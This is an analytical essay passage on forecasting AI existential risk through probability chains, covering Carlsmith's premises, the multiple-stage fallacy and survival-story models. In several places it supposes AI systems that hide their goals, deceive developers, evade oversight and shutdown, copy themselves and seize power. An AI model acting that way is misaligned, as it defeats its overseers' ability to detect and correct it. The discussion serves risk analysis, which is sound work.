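The last premise is true almost by definition. Dung calls an AI "capable" of disempowering humanity only if its attempt would succeed, so the premise can fail only if the AI succeeds after the deadline. The question that divided Carlsmith from the superforecasters therefore arises at the first premise. Someone who doubts that AI could ever overcome human resistance would give a low probability to Carlsmith's disempowerment premise, but in Dung's version she should give it to the first premise, even if she expects AI to become better than humans at science, strategy and hacking.

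Dung defends that premise partly by noting that language models improve as developers train larger ones on more data. For the second, he cites financial incentives and military competition, as Carlsmith does, and also the number of possible builders. Computing power gets cheaper and new methods are hard to keep secret, so once one company can build such AI, many others will follow. The number of builders also supports his premise about misalignment, since everyone who builds a sufficiently powerful system would have to get its goals right, and a single failure would make the premise true. He supports the fourth premise with instrumental convergence, so the objections that Thorstad and Tarsney raise to that idea apply directly to this premise, whereas Carlsmith treats the same issue as part of the difficulty of alignment.

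Dung assigns no probabilities but encourages readers to supply their own. A reader who gives each of the first four premises 80% and treats the last as certain gets 41%. At 50% each, the result is about 6%. These results aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, because Dung allows thirty more years and doesn't require disempowerment to be an existential catastrophe. He also has no separate premise about an earlier disaster that people might recover from. When he argues that someone will build the AI, he considers the objection that such a disaster would warn people in time.

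### Finding the disagreement

Several researchers and philosophers reviewed Carlsmith's report and assigned probabilities to his premises. Kokotajlo put the overall chance of catastrophe at 65%, while Thorstad put it at 0.00002%, or one in five million. They almost agree about timelines, with Kokotajlo at 77% and Thorstad at 75%, so debating when APS systems will arrive wouldn't bring their estimates closer. They disagree much more about alignment difficulty (75% and 0.1%) and disempowerment (95% and 0.5%). One would expect them to dispute these premises, since Kokotajlo has written about how Cortés and Pizarro conquered empires with small forces, and Thorstad doubts instrumental convergence.

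Several smaller disagreements can also produce a large difference in the total. Another reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, gave the same numbers as Carlsmith for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. But he put timelines at 25%, disempowerment at 20% and catastrophe at 50%, so his total was 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's. From the totals alone, the two might have concluded that they disagreed on every premise.

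A chain also shows which premise is most worth investigating. Doubling any one probability doubles the result, so the premises that matter most are those for which a person's plausible estimates vary by the largest factor. Carlsmith's estimate for catastrophe is already 95%, and raising it to 100% would increase his total only from 5.1% to 5.4%. Raising disempowerment from 40% to 80% would increase it to about 10%. He would therefore learn more from studying how people might recover from a large AI disaster than from trying to become certain that the loss of human power would be bad.

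Readers can make such changes themselves. Someone who is now sure that APS systems will be possible by 2070 can replace Carlsmith's 65% with 100% and keep his other numbers, which gives 7.9%. The increase is modest because most of his doubt is about the later premises. Faster progress in AI would make catastrophe likely on his chain only if it also raised those later probabilities, perhaps by leaving less time to learn from mistakes.

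### What does a chain require?

The product equals the probability of catastrophe only if every step is necessary. Otherwise it leaves out some routes to catastrophe, which is why Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his 5%.

People must also agree on what each step means. Carlsmith admits that his premises, which use phrases like "much harder" and "strong incentives," are too imprecise for a prediction market. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers, based on two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them. The superforecasters also gave APS systems an 80% chance of being possible by 2070 but gave AGI only a 40% chance of existing by then. Carlsmith notes that these numbers are technically compatible, since the two terms have different definitions, but he isn't sure the difference justifies so large a gap. However, a very exact definition can exclude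 scenarios that are just as dangerous as the ones it includes.

Finally, each probability must account for all the earlier steps, so removing a step can change the numbers that follow. In an appendix, Carlsmith shortens his argument to three premises and leaves out the one about incentives. He then lowers his probability for the alignment difficulty premise from 40% to 35%, because unsafe systems are less likely to look attractive in a world where nobody has a strong reason to build APS systems. It is much harder than this to imagine a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and judge how well people would respond. Critics of this method suspect that most people who try don't change their estimates enough.

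## Does multiplying steps make the risk look too small?

If an outcome requires five steps that each have an 80% probability, its chance is 33%. Ten such steps give 11%, and twenty give about 1%. In deflation by conjunction, a writer who wants an outcome to look improbable keeps adding steps until it does, without ever stating a number that sounds unreasonable.

Splitting a step shouldn't change the total. Suppose someone gives 80% to "the company launches the product", then splits this into "the engineers finish it" and "the managers approve it". If the two new steps are equally likely, each needs about 89%, because 0.89 × 0.89 is roughly 0.8. If she gives each of them 80% instead, the total falls to 64%. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the chain rule is false. He agrees with the critics that people often put the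 wrong numbers into it.

### Trump's six stages

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame" around the party convention, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. As Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning at 75%.

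In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used this case to warn against the whole method. He thinks step-by-step estimates come out too low because people make three errors.

People estimating the probability of a later step don't fully assume that the earlier steps have happened, because imagining a surprise changes their minds much less than living through one. Silver surely knew about conditional probability, but Yudkowsky suspects that he pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates in the spring, instead of a Trump who had already surprised everyone four times.

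People also overlook other routes to the outcome, so they count a step as necessary when it isn't. Yudkowsky didn't think this mattered much in Silver's case, but Arbital's later account notes that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight, so he never had to win the sixth.

Finally, people favour middling probabilities. A 75% chance of passing two stages requires about 80% for one and 90% for the other, and such numbers can sound overconfident without a market to back them up. But someone who cautiously gives 50% to each of ten steps is implying 99.9% confidence that the outcome won't happen. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more steps.

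The Trump case is weaker evidence against Silver's method than it first appears. Silver's 25% for the last two stages covered every way Trump could have got through the first four, including barely surviving them, while market prices reflected that he was well ahead. If Silver had given the last two stages a combined 75% from the start, his total would have risen only to about 5%, because most of his doubt concerned the early stages. Yudkowsky accepts that a low initial estimate might not have been crazy. One surprising nomination also can't show how often such estimates are too low.

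### When several steps share a cause

An invented example shows how much damage poor conditioning can do. An island festival can open only if five boats arrive from five different harbours. In calm weather each boat has a 90% chance of arriving, and in a storm each has a 10% chance. Calm and stormy weather are equally likely, and the whole region gets the same weather. Taken alone, each boat has a 50% chance of arriving:

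0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

An organiser who treats the boats as independent multiplies 50% by itself five times and gets 3.1%. But the weather is a common cause, an underlying condition that makes all five arrivals likely or unlikely together. The correct calculation handles calm and stormy weather separately and then combines them:

0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.1^5 = 0.295

The festival has a 29.5% chance of opening, more than nine times what the organiser thought. The chain rule gives the same answer if she updates her view of the weather as the boats come in.

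| Boat | Chance it arrives, given that the earlier ones did | Chance that all the boats so far arrive |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 82% | 41% |
| Third | 89% | 36.5% |
| Fourth | 89.9% | 32.8% |
| Fifth | 90% | 29.5% |

The first arrival raises the probability of calm weather from 50% to 90%, so almost all of the adjustment should come at the second boat. An organiser who knows this in principle might still adjust too little. If she gives the five boats 50%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 70%, she is conditioning in the right direction at every step, but the product is 9.6%, about a third of the correct figure.

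In a chain about AI, the difficulty of alignment could be a common cause of several steps. If it is very hard to give AI systems good goals, companies are more likely to deploy dangerous systems by mistake, and the well-behaved AI that might help people contain them is less likely to exist. The competence of governments could be another, since a government that failed to prevent a large disaster may also respond badly to it.

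One step can also make a later one less likely. A disaster that does a trillion dollars of damage might frighten governments into banning the AI systems responsible, which would make permanent disempowerment less likely than if the systems had done the same damage unnoticed. An estimate that ignored this reaction would be too high. To show that a chain's estimate is too low, critics therefore have to argue that the connections between steps mostly make later steps more likely, not just that the connections exist.

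*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that the steps in such arguments are correlated, and that people nearly always underestimate how strongly. As an illustration, its author compared the probabilities that the reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave to his six premises. In thirteen of the fifteen pairs of premises, reviewers who gave a higher probability to one premise tended to give a higher probability to the other. The author puts almost no weight on this result as a statistical test. The result is also more about the reviewers than the world, since it suggests that some people are generally more worried than others, which could be true even if the premises had little to do with each other.

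A reviewer who wants to condition properly on the earlier premises may also need to trust her own judgment less as she goes. *Multiple stages of fallacy* compares her to a trader who bets against the market's price for Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday, and loses money each time. On Thursday she should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even if her reasons for each bet were unrelated. Similarly, a reviewer who doubts the first three premises should imagine that she was wrong about all of them and that more worried people were right. She should then trust those people more about the fourth.

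That is a lot to imagine. It is easier for the organiser to estimate the chances in calm weather and in a storm, then average them according to how likely each is, than to ask how confident she would be in the fifth boat after watching four arrive. A forecaster could similarly work through an AI chain once assuming alignment is hard and once assuming it is easy. This only accounts for the common causes she has thought of, but those are probably the ones critics will raise.

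### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky also called a post by the blogger Jeff Kaufman an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics would work for him, listing roughly thirty things that could go wrong. Cryonics companies freeze people after death in the hope that future technology will revive them.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replies to each charge. Each of his estimates assumed that everything earlier had gone well, as he had explained in a footnote. For example, the collapse of society would also bankrupt his cryonics company, so his estimate of the bankruptcy risk covered only cases where society survived.

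Kaufman concedes that it is hard to condition each step enough on the success of the earlier ones, and calls this a real reason to take such predictions less seriously. He did try. For example, he gave a low probability to the worry that simulating his brain would cost too much, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post doubted that anyone could do this thirty times. By Kaufman's numbers, there was only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, there would probably be some explanation, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, which would also be more likely to develop the technology for revival.

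Kaufman answers that he could see only one route to revival that mattered, which was to scan the frozen brain and run it on a computer. He put the chance of reviving the body itself below 0.1% because the chemicals that protect it during freezing are so toxic. This seems a good answer, since a list of necessary steps is a mistake only if other routes have a meaningful chance of success.

Kaufman agrees that people have to guard against middling probabilities. Someone might give 50% to her country going to war, and also 50% each to war with Russia and war with China. These numbers are inconsistent unless she expects her country to fight both or neither. Kaufman had made a similar mistake in the first version of his cryonics model, which had so many "other" categories that unspecified problems had a 75% chance of ruining the plan. He corrected this in a second version, which Yudkowsky still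 objected to. As for whether he was a motivated sceptic, Kaufman had wanted cryonics to work. Before building the model, he chose the probability that would persuade him to sign up, and the model's estimate was lower.

Several commenters thought the word "fallacy" was part of the problem. It can mean the errors Yudkowsky describes or any multiplication of probabilities across several stages. People who use it in the second sense can dismiss an estimate just by counting its steps, without finding an error in it.

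### Fewer steps

Carlsmith raises much the same three worries about his own six premises. He would add a percentage point or two to his total to cover other routes to catastrophe. His reply to the other two worries is that someone who forecasts the conclusion directly, or from one or two broad premises, can easily overlook how many separate things have to happen. Finding a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and some outcomes do have many requirements.

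He also tried to check whether the number of premises had affected his answer. His three-premise version also gives about 5%, and both versions give about 95% when he restates them in terms of humanity coming through safely. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because he was deliberately making his numbers consistent and was used to thinking in six premises. A better test would give the three-premise version to one group of forecasters and the six-premise version to another. If the second group's overall risk estimates were much lower, the number of steps would be partly responsible.

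### How people judge combinations

Psychologists have found that people often rate a combination of events as too likely when they judge it as a whole. In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared about social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% committed the conjunction fallacy by choosing the second answer, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

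Some of the students may have assumed that "bank teller" meant one who wasn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman avoided that problem in another experiment, with professional forecasters at a 1982 conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made the longer story more believable even though it required more to happen.

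Maya Bar-Hillel found a similar bias in 1973 without using a story. People could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was 50% red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time. Most preferred the seven draws, even though that bet had a 48% chance of winning (0.9^7) and the single draw had a 50% chance. One explanation is that people start from the 90% and don't reduce it enough.

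These findings support using probability chains. A detailed account of how an AI deceives its developers and seizes power may seem more probable than it is because each event leads naturally to the next. A reader who estimates the probability of each event separately and multiplies them has some protection against this. But the experiments tested how people judge the whole combination, not whether people who multiply get the right answer, so the results are compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that such people tend to get a number that is too low.

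Other experiments suggest how that could happen. Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that a category seems more probable when people see its parts listed, an effect they called unpacking. One group of students estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States were from natural causes. Another group gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and these added up to 73%.

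A chain unpacks the ways a catastrophe could fail to happen. For example, companies might never be able to build dangerous AI, they might have little reason to, or alignment might turn out to be manageable. Each possibility gets its own share of the probability, so the total for "no catastrophe" may grow just because it has been divided up. Yudkowsky objected that Kaufman's corrected model was an unpacking trick of this kind. The best direct remedy is probably to ask the forecaster for a single overall estimate as well. If that estimate differs from the product of the steps by a large factor, at least one of the two is wrong, and the forecaster can look for the reason.

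### Do people forecast better in steps?

Researchers have tested whether breaking up an estimate makes it more accurate, but mostly for quantities rather than probabilities. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong had 280 people estimate unfamiliar numbers either directly or by multiplying several components. Multiplying components improved the estimates when the answer was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but often made them worse for more ordinary numbers. In *Divide and Conquer?* (1993), Max Henrion and colleagues asked people for ranges of uncertainty and found that breaking the problem up did not improve accuracy.

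The extreme answers in MacGregor and Armstrong's "extreme and uncertain" category were very large numbers, so the probability of AI catastrophe doesn't clearly belong there. When someone estimates a huge total, errors in the components can partly cancel out. But if people estimate each probability too close to 50% in a chain of fairly likely steps, every error lowers the product.

Kaufman defends chains from practical experience. Businesses often predict how many people will buy something by estimating what share will see an advertisement, click on it, and complete each later step. He says this works much better than guessing the final share directly. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, one reader quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that first identified superforecasters. The participant recalled that the top forecasters used staged estimates all the time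 and that nobody seemed to find them inaccurate.

Neither example is a controlled test, and the business one is easier to estimate than the AI case. A company can measure what share of the people who clicked went on to buy, so its data already reflect whatever made those people click, but nobody has data on how governments behave after AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage. The evidence that staged estimates come out too low is no better. *Multiple stages of fallacy* holds that they do, but reports seeing no good evidence for this, though people often claim it as an empirical fact.

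### Bentham's Bulldog and his five stages

A recent dispute shows how hard it is to tell whether someone has committed the fallacy. In *against if anyone builds it everyone dies*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviews the book by Yudkowsky and Soares and explains why he is less pessimistic than they are. He lists five things that could prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI, and estimates how likely each is to prevent it if the others have failed.

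| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does, if everything above has failed | Chance that catastrophe is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training gives AI acceptable goals | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better methods that work | 70% | 8.1% |
| People see AI attempt something terrible and shut it down | 60% | 3.2% |
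| AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Despite the low total, he thinks a 2.6% chance of losing everything is totally insane and wants the world to do much more about it. He gives a separate figure of about 8% for catastrophes in which people use AI to kill or disempower humanity.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, accuses Bentham's Bulldog of all three errors Yudkowsky describes. His most specific charge is that Bentham's Bulldog counts the same reasons twice. The third stage assumes that ordinary training has failed, yet one reason given for optimism there is that developers can shape an AI's drives through reinforcement learning (rewarding it for good behaviour), which is already part of ordinary training. Another reason is that researchers may catch an AI scheming. Harms replies that catching it doesn't fix its goals, and that if the discovery scares people into stopping,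 that possibility belongs in the first or fourth stage.

Harms also lists routes to disaster that the five stages leave out. One badly behaved AI might cause a disaster even if nearly all the others behaved well, and people might gradually lose power without any AI attempting a takeover. On middling probabilities, he objects to Bentham's Bulldog taking "the outside view on each step", which means relying on general experience of how uncertain such questions are. Harms thinks that someone who has chosen to imagine a very particular world can't then assign it a generic probability. He would use just two stages: people might not build superintelligence, and if they do, it might turn out fine.

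In a defence that Harms quotes, Bentham's Bulldog accepts that enough stages and enough false modesty can make almost anything look improbable, but says he explicitly assumed that the other safeguards had failed. He also says the Trump case is different, because a candidate who has passed three stages will very likely pass the rest, whereas better methods might still align an AI that ordinary training has failed to align. He adds that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the many probabilities an argument needs.

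The answer depends on why ordinary training failed. If it left the AI with slightly wrong goals that anyone could see, better methods might well correct them. If it produced an AI that hides its goals, the same skill would help it get past the better methods and avoid blunders that would lead people to shut it down. Concealment would then defeat several safeguards at once, like the storm in the festival example. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't separate these cases, so it's hard to know how far his 70% and 60% allow for the second. A reader of his review made the related complaint that any mistakes in his estimates are likely to be correlated.

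Harms's argument about the fourth stage is weaker. To show that 60% is too high, he lists five things that have to go right: the AI must be frightening, people must notice, they must unite against it, they must win, and they must then ban the technology more or less permanently. He borrows a point from Bentham's Bulldog, that five steps with an 80% chance each have only a one in three chance of all happening. This applies deflation by conjunction to a reason for hope. It isn't necessarily wrong, but a world that had united to defeat a dangerous AI would surely be more likely than today's world to ban it afterwards, so 80% may be too low for the last step.

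If better conditioning led Bentham's Bulldog to halve his confidence in the third and fourth safeguards, to 35% and 30%, his estimate would rise from 2.6% to 9.8%, close to the 10% that he attributes to Toby Ord. But even if he gave the last three safeguards no chance of working, the estimate would only reach 27%, because he would still think it possible that nobody builds the AI or that ordinary training works. Most of the remaining gap between his estimate and Yudkowsky's comes from the 70% chance he gives ordinary training of working. Harms considers that the hardest of their disagreements to resolve, and it would remain however many stages they used.

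## Can the default form be deflated in the same way?

A default presumption can also be deflated by conjunction, even though it doesn't come with steps to multiply. Anyone who presumes that AI will dominate unless a safeguard works still has to judge whether one will. Some people have listed everything that has to go right for humanity to survive, and a long list of this kind makes survival look improbable. Others have listed the safeguards that would all have to fail, in which case a long list makes catastrophe look improbable instead.

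### Everything that has to go right

In 2022 Soares explained why he puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes above 90%. He argued that survival is a small target because so many things have to go right. He was replying to people who had the impression that he saw ruin as the small target and expected humanity to hit it.

Soares lists about sixteen conditions and says that the list is incomplete. Some concern the state of the world. There has to be a way to use early AGI to protect the world, a leading organisation has to know about it and accept it, and that organisation needs enough time to build a safe system before a rival builds a dangerous one. Researchers also have to notice every lethal problem in advance and solve it, mostly without an AGI to study. Inside the organisation, managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and nobody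 can leak the technology.

Soares gives no probability for any of the 16 conditions. A reader might give each one an 86% chance, assuming that humanity had met the earlier ones. The chance of survival would then be about 9% (0.86^16), so she would agree with Soares about ruin even though she thought each condition was likely to be met.

Soares has warned other people about the multiple-stage fallacy, and he raises the objection that his own argument may commit it, because its conditions are correlated. A civilisation that can solve one of these problems is probably better at solving the rest, so he accepts that the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate probabilities. The festival example shows how much higher it could be. If the five boats stand for five conditions for survival, and calm weather stands for a competent humanity, the chance of survival rises from 3.1%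 to 29.5% and the chance of ruin falls from 96.9% to 70.5%.

He answers that the weather is probably stormy. He points to the American government's early response to Covid, when officials blocked private testing, seized protective equipment that states had bought and told citizens not to use it. He doubts that a frightening AI accident would make people take the danger seriously, since the pandemic was also a warning and the world responded badly.

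This answer works if he is right about the weather. Suppose that humanity has only a 10% chance of being competent, and that the other numbers stay the same:

0.1 × 0.9^5 + 0.9 × 0.1^5 = 0.059

Ruin is then 94% likely, and in this example it stays above 90% as long as competence is less than about 17% likely.

So the length of the list matters less than how confident Soares can be that people will handle AI badly. One government's mistakes in early 2020 are weak evidence for that. Scientists had working vaccines within a year, with extensive funding from the same government, and governments dealt well with another global danger through the Montreal Protocol. Soares also cites how few researchers were working seriously on alignment. This is more relevant, but that number can change faster than a civilisation's general competence.

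He says that listing more hurdles can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. That is true only if a competent humanity would almost certainly clear them all. With a 90% chance at each of sixteen hurdles, even a competent humanity would clear them all less than a fifth of the time. A long list can still lower the estimate of survival after allowing for competence as a common cause.

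Soares also grants that some of his conditions can replace others. A very good technical solution might make it less important for the organisation to be well run, and people might avoid the problem altogether by copying human brains into computers before they build AGI. One reader noticed a larger gap, which is that the argument assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If it probably wouldn't, most of the conditions aren't necessary. The superforecasters' low estimate for Carlsmith's disempowerment premise is a reason to take that doubt seriously.

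### Many routes to disaster

Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy has a counterpart, the reverse multiple-stage fallacy, which makes an outcome look too likely. Someone lists many ways the outcome could happen, slightly overestimates the probability of each, and combines them. If ten independent routes to disaster each have a 2% chance, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. If she gives each route 5%, which sounds just as modest, the total is about 40%. She can raise it further by adding routes or splitting the ones she has.

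People seldom do this calculation openly. More often they call the case for an outcome "disjunctive" and leave readers to infer that it is likely. Bensinger does something close to this in his post for MIRI. He says the claim that STEM-level AGI can quickly outperform humans has "a disjunctive character", because any one of several advantages would be enough, such as speed, mathematical ability or the capacity to use more hardware. The opposite claim, which he calls conjunctive, is that AI reaches roughly human scientific ability and stays there long enough for people to adapt.

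Suppose there are four such advantages and each has a 50% chance of being enough. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is enough is about 94%. But they could all meet the same obstacle. If scientific progress depends mainly on slow experiments, thinking faster, being better at mathematics and running on more computers may all help less than Bensinger expects. If the four advantages always succeed or fail together, the chance is only 50%. He may well be right that AI will pass through the human range quickly, but calling the argument "disjunctive" doesn't establish that without some estimate of how likely each advantage is to be enough and how closely they are connected.

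### Four survival stories

The second way of deflating a default starts from the safeguards. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with a two-premise argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. A survival story is an account of how humanity avoids this, and in each story one of the premises is false. They think that four stories matter most:

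- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that does have destructive goals.

They compare the four to slices of Swiss cheese. *What are the odds?* (2025) traces this model to work by Reason in 1997. Each slice is a barrier, each hole is a failure, and an accident happens only if a path runs through a hole in every slice.

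To estimate the chance of destruction, Cappelen and colleagues multiply together the chance that each safeguard fails given that the earlier ones have failed. They illustrate this with several imaginary people.

| Chance that the safeguard works, if those above it have failed | Strong optimist | Pessimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
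| Cultural plateau | 90% | 10% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Alignment | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Oversight | 90% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | 0.01% | 65.6% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% |

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh describes this approach as starting from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then reasoning about how something might save it. That is a default presumption, but once someone puts numbers on the ways of being saved, it becomes a probability chain with four steps and can be deflated like any other chain. If the moderate optimist thinks of a fifth safeguard with a 50% chance of working, her estimate of destruction falls to 3.1%. With ten such safeguards, it falls to 0.1%. Even the pessimist, who gives each safeguard only a 10% chance, would get below 5% with twenty-nine. *What are the odds?* makes a related criticism, that the strength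 of a Swiss cheese model also depends on the number of layers and whether they are independent.

An arithmetic error happens to show how the number of safeguards affects the result. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a hesitant pessimist who gives each of four safeguards a 5% to 25% chance of working, and they put her estimate of destruction between roughly 24% and 81%. The upper figure is right, but the lower one should be about 32% (0.75^4). A fifth safeguard at 25% would bring it down to 24%.

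They also write that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does. That factor applies to destruction, which the optimist puts at 0.01% and the pessimist at 65.61%. Their estimates of survival are 99.99% and 34.39%, which differ by a factor of about 2.9. The larger factor still matters because it shows how far two people can disagree about destruction after disagreeing by the same amount about each of four safeguards.

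### How much optimism does a low estimate need?

Cappelen and colleagues argue that the risk is probably at least 5%, and that anyone who puts it lower must be very confident in particular survival stories. Suppose someone gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity. To keep the risk below 5%, she must give alignment and oversight together at least 75%.

Those numbers sound bold partly because each covers two safeguards. A 75% chance that alignment or oversight works is the same as a 50% chance for alignment and, if it fails, 50% for oversight. An 80% chance of at least one of the two plateaus is about 55% for the first and, if it doesn't happen, 55% for the second. Someone who gives each of the four safeguards a 53% chance of working if the earlier ones fail gets a risk just under 5%, and few people would call her a strong optimist. The same beliefs therefore seem overconfident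 when divided into two stages and moderate when divided into four, and a reader who is comfortable with only one version hasn't yet settled on an estimate.

A strong optimist could also reach a low estimate through one safeguard alone. If she is 95% sure that alignment will work, she gets a risk of 5% at most, even if she has no faith in the other three safeguards. Svarc, who defends the alignment story, suggests that to rule out the strong optimist, critics would have to show that 90% or more is unreasonable for each safeguard.

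The estimates also cover a very long time. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years, whereas Carlsmith's deadline is 2070 and Dung's is 2100. A constant risk of one in ten thousand a year adds up to about 0.5% over fifty years and 26% over three thousand. The long period explains why Cappelen and his coauthors are so pessimistic about oversight. Every method of control depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and small risks accumulate. They also expect the balance between danger and safety to fluctuate as AI improves, so even if safety methods are usually ahead, they will sometimes fall behind.

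A ban also looks weak over such a long span, since it would have to last for millennia. Cappelen and colleagues note that people have abandoned or restricted some technologies after accidents, such as airships and nuclear reactors, but that none of these cases shows that such a lesson can last a thousand years. None of these technologies is nearly that old, however, so this tells us little. A temporary ban could still help. If it lasted fifty years and then collapsed, the cultural plateau would have failed, but researchers might have solved alignment in that time. Someone filling in the table has to include that possibility in her number for alignment.

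Their definition of destruction covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can't make meaningful choices. It leaves out a future in which AI systems hold political control but people still run their private lives. Humanity would have lost its power over its future in that case, so an estimate of AI catastrophe that includes it should be higher than the figures in the table.

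### Are there many chances to stop?

Some sceptics list opportunities instead of safeguards. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this "checkpoints" argument from several public statements. The psychologist Steven Pinker advises people who fear a malevolent, all-powerful computer not to build one. The AI researcher Blake Richards and his co-authors point out that a superintelligence would at first need people to supply its energy and chips, so it would have reason to keep them alive until the economy was fully automated. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. (He has since become more worried, mainly about malicious use.)

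The reconstruction has five checkpoints. People decide whether to build a superintelligence, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy, and whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction. At the fifth checkpoint, they can shut it down. If people had a 60% chance of stopping the danger at each checkpoint, the danger would get past all five about 1% of the time (0.4^5).

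As Swoboda and colleagues formulate it, however, the argument's conclusion is only that humans are *able* to prevent disaster. A smoker is able to refuse every cigarette in a packet of twenty, but having twenty chances to stop doesn't make it nearly certain that she will, because whatever made her light the first one is probably still there when she reaches for the second.

AI could be similar, and Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints share a weakness. A superintelligence could earn money in financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and keep copies of itself in many places. These abilities would get it past the last four checkpoints whether or not people had meant to give it anything. If those four work or fail together, with a 60% chance of working, the danger gets through 16% of the time instead of 1%. If they are almost useless, it gets through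 nearly 40% of the time, and safety depends almost entirely on the first decision.

This reply is strong if the system is a superintelligence, partly because of how superintelligence is defined, but Carlsmith's APS systems could be much weaker. With such systems, Carlsmith thinks people might contain a series of increasingly serious failures, with each one leading to recalls, new laws, better safety standards and perhaps international agreements.

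Carlsmith also describes how this process could break down. If AI takes over much of AI research, its abilities may grow too fast for people to learn from mistakes. If safe systems cost more or do less, careful companies will struggle to compete with careless ones. Some dangerous systems may also behave well for a long time after release, until other failures have caused so much disruption that seizing power is worth the risk. In that case, an early disaster weakens the later checkpoints because it distracts the people who would have to act on them.

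Swoboda and colleagues think the first checkpoint, before anyone builds a superintelligence, is the most promising. But people would still have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and rivals would have to agree to hold back. New abilities can be hard to predict, and tools for explaining what happens inside an AI can produce plausible but misleading results. Swoboda and colleagues also note that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, called for in March 2023. That shows how hard it was to get a voluntary pause before a serious accident, but it is much weaker evidence of what companies and governments would do after one.

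### Turning a chain around

Each step towards catastrophe can also be described as the failure of a safeguard. Cappelen and colleagues point out that denying any one of Dung's premises yields a survival story. For instance, his premise that someone will build dangerous AI is false if humanity bans such AI. A forecaster can therefore restate a chain of steps to catastrophe as a list of reasons why things might turn out well.

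Carlsmith does this in the appendix to his report. In the shorter of his two positive versions, he gives a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build APS systems affordably before 2070. If somebody can, he gives a 65% chance that safe systems won't be much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones. If they are much harder, he gives an 80% chance that the unsafe systems won't disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale. Out of a hundred possible futures, 35 are safe for the first reason. Of the other 65, about 42 are safe for the second, and about 18 of the remaining 23 are safe for the third. The total is about 95, which matches his estimate of a 5% risk.

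It has to match if his beliefs are coherent, because giving a statement a probability of 35% means giving its denial 65%. Each number in the positive version is therefore 100% minus the corresponding number in the negative one, and subtracting the safe futures one group at a time is the same calculation as multiplying the chances that each protection fails.

People's actual estimates may not be so consistent. If someone is asked whether alignment will be very hard, she may think mainly of reasons why it would be and say 60%. If she is asked instead whether it will be manageable, she may think of reasons for hope and again say 60%. Splitting one side of a question into parts can have a similar effect, as it did when students gave separate estimates for different causes of death.

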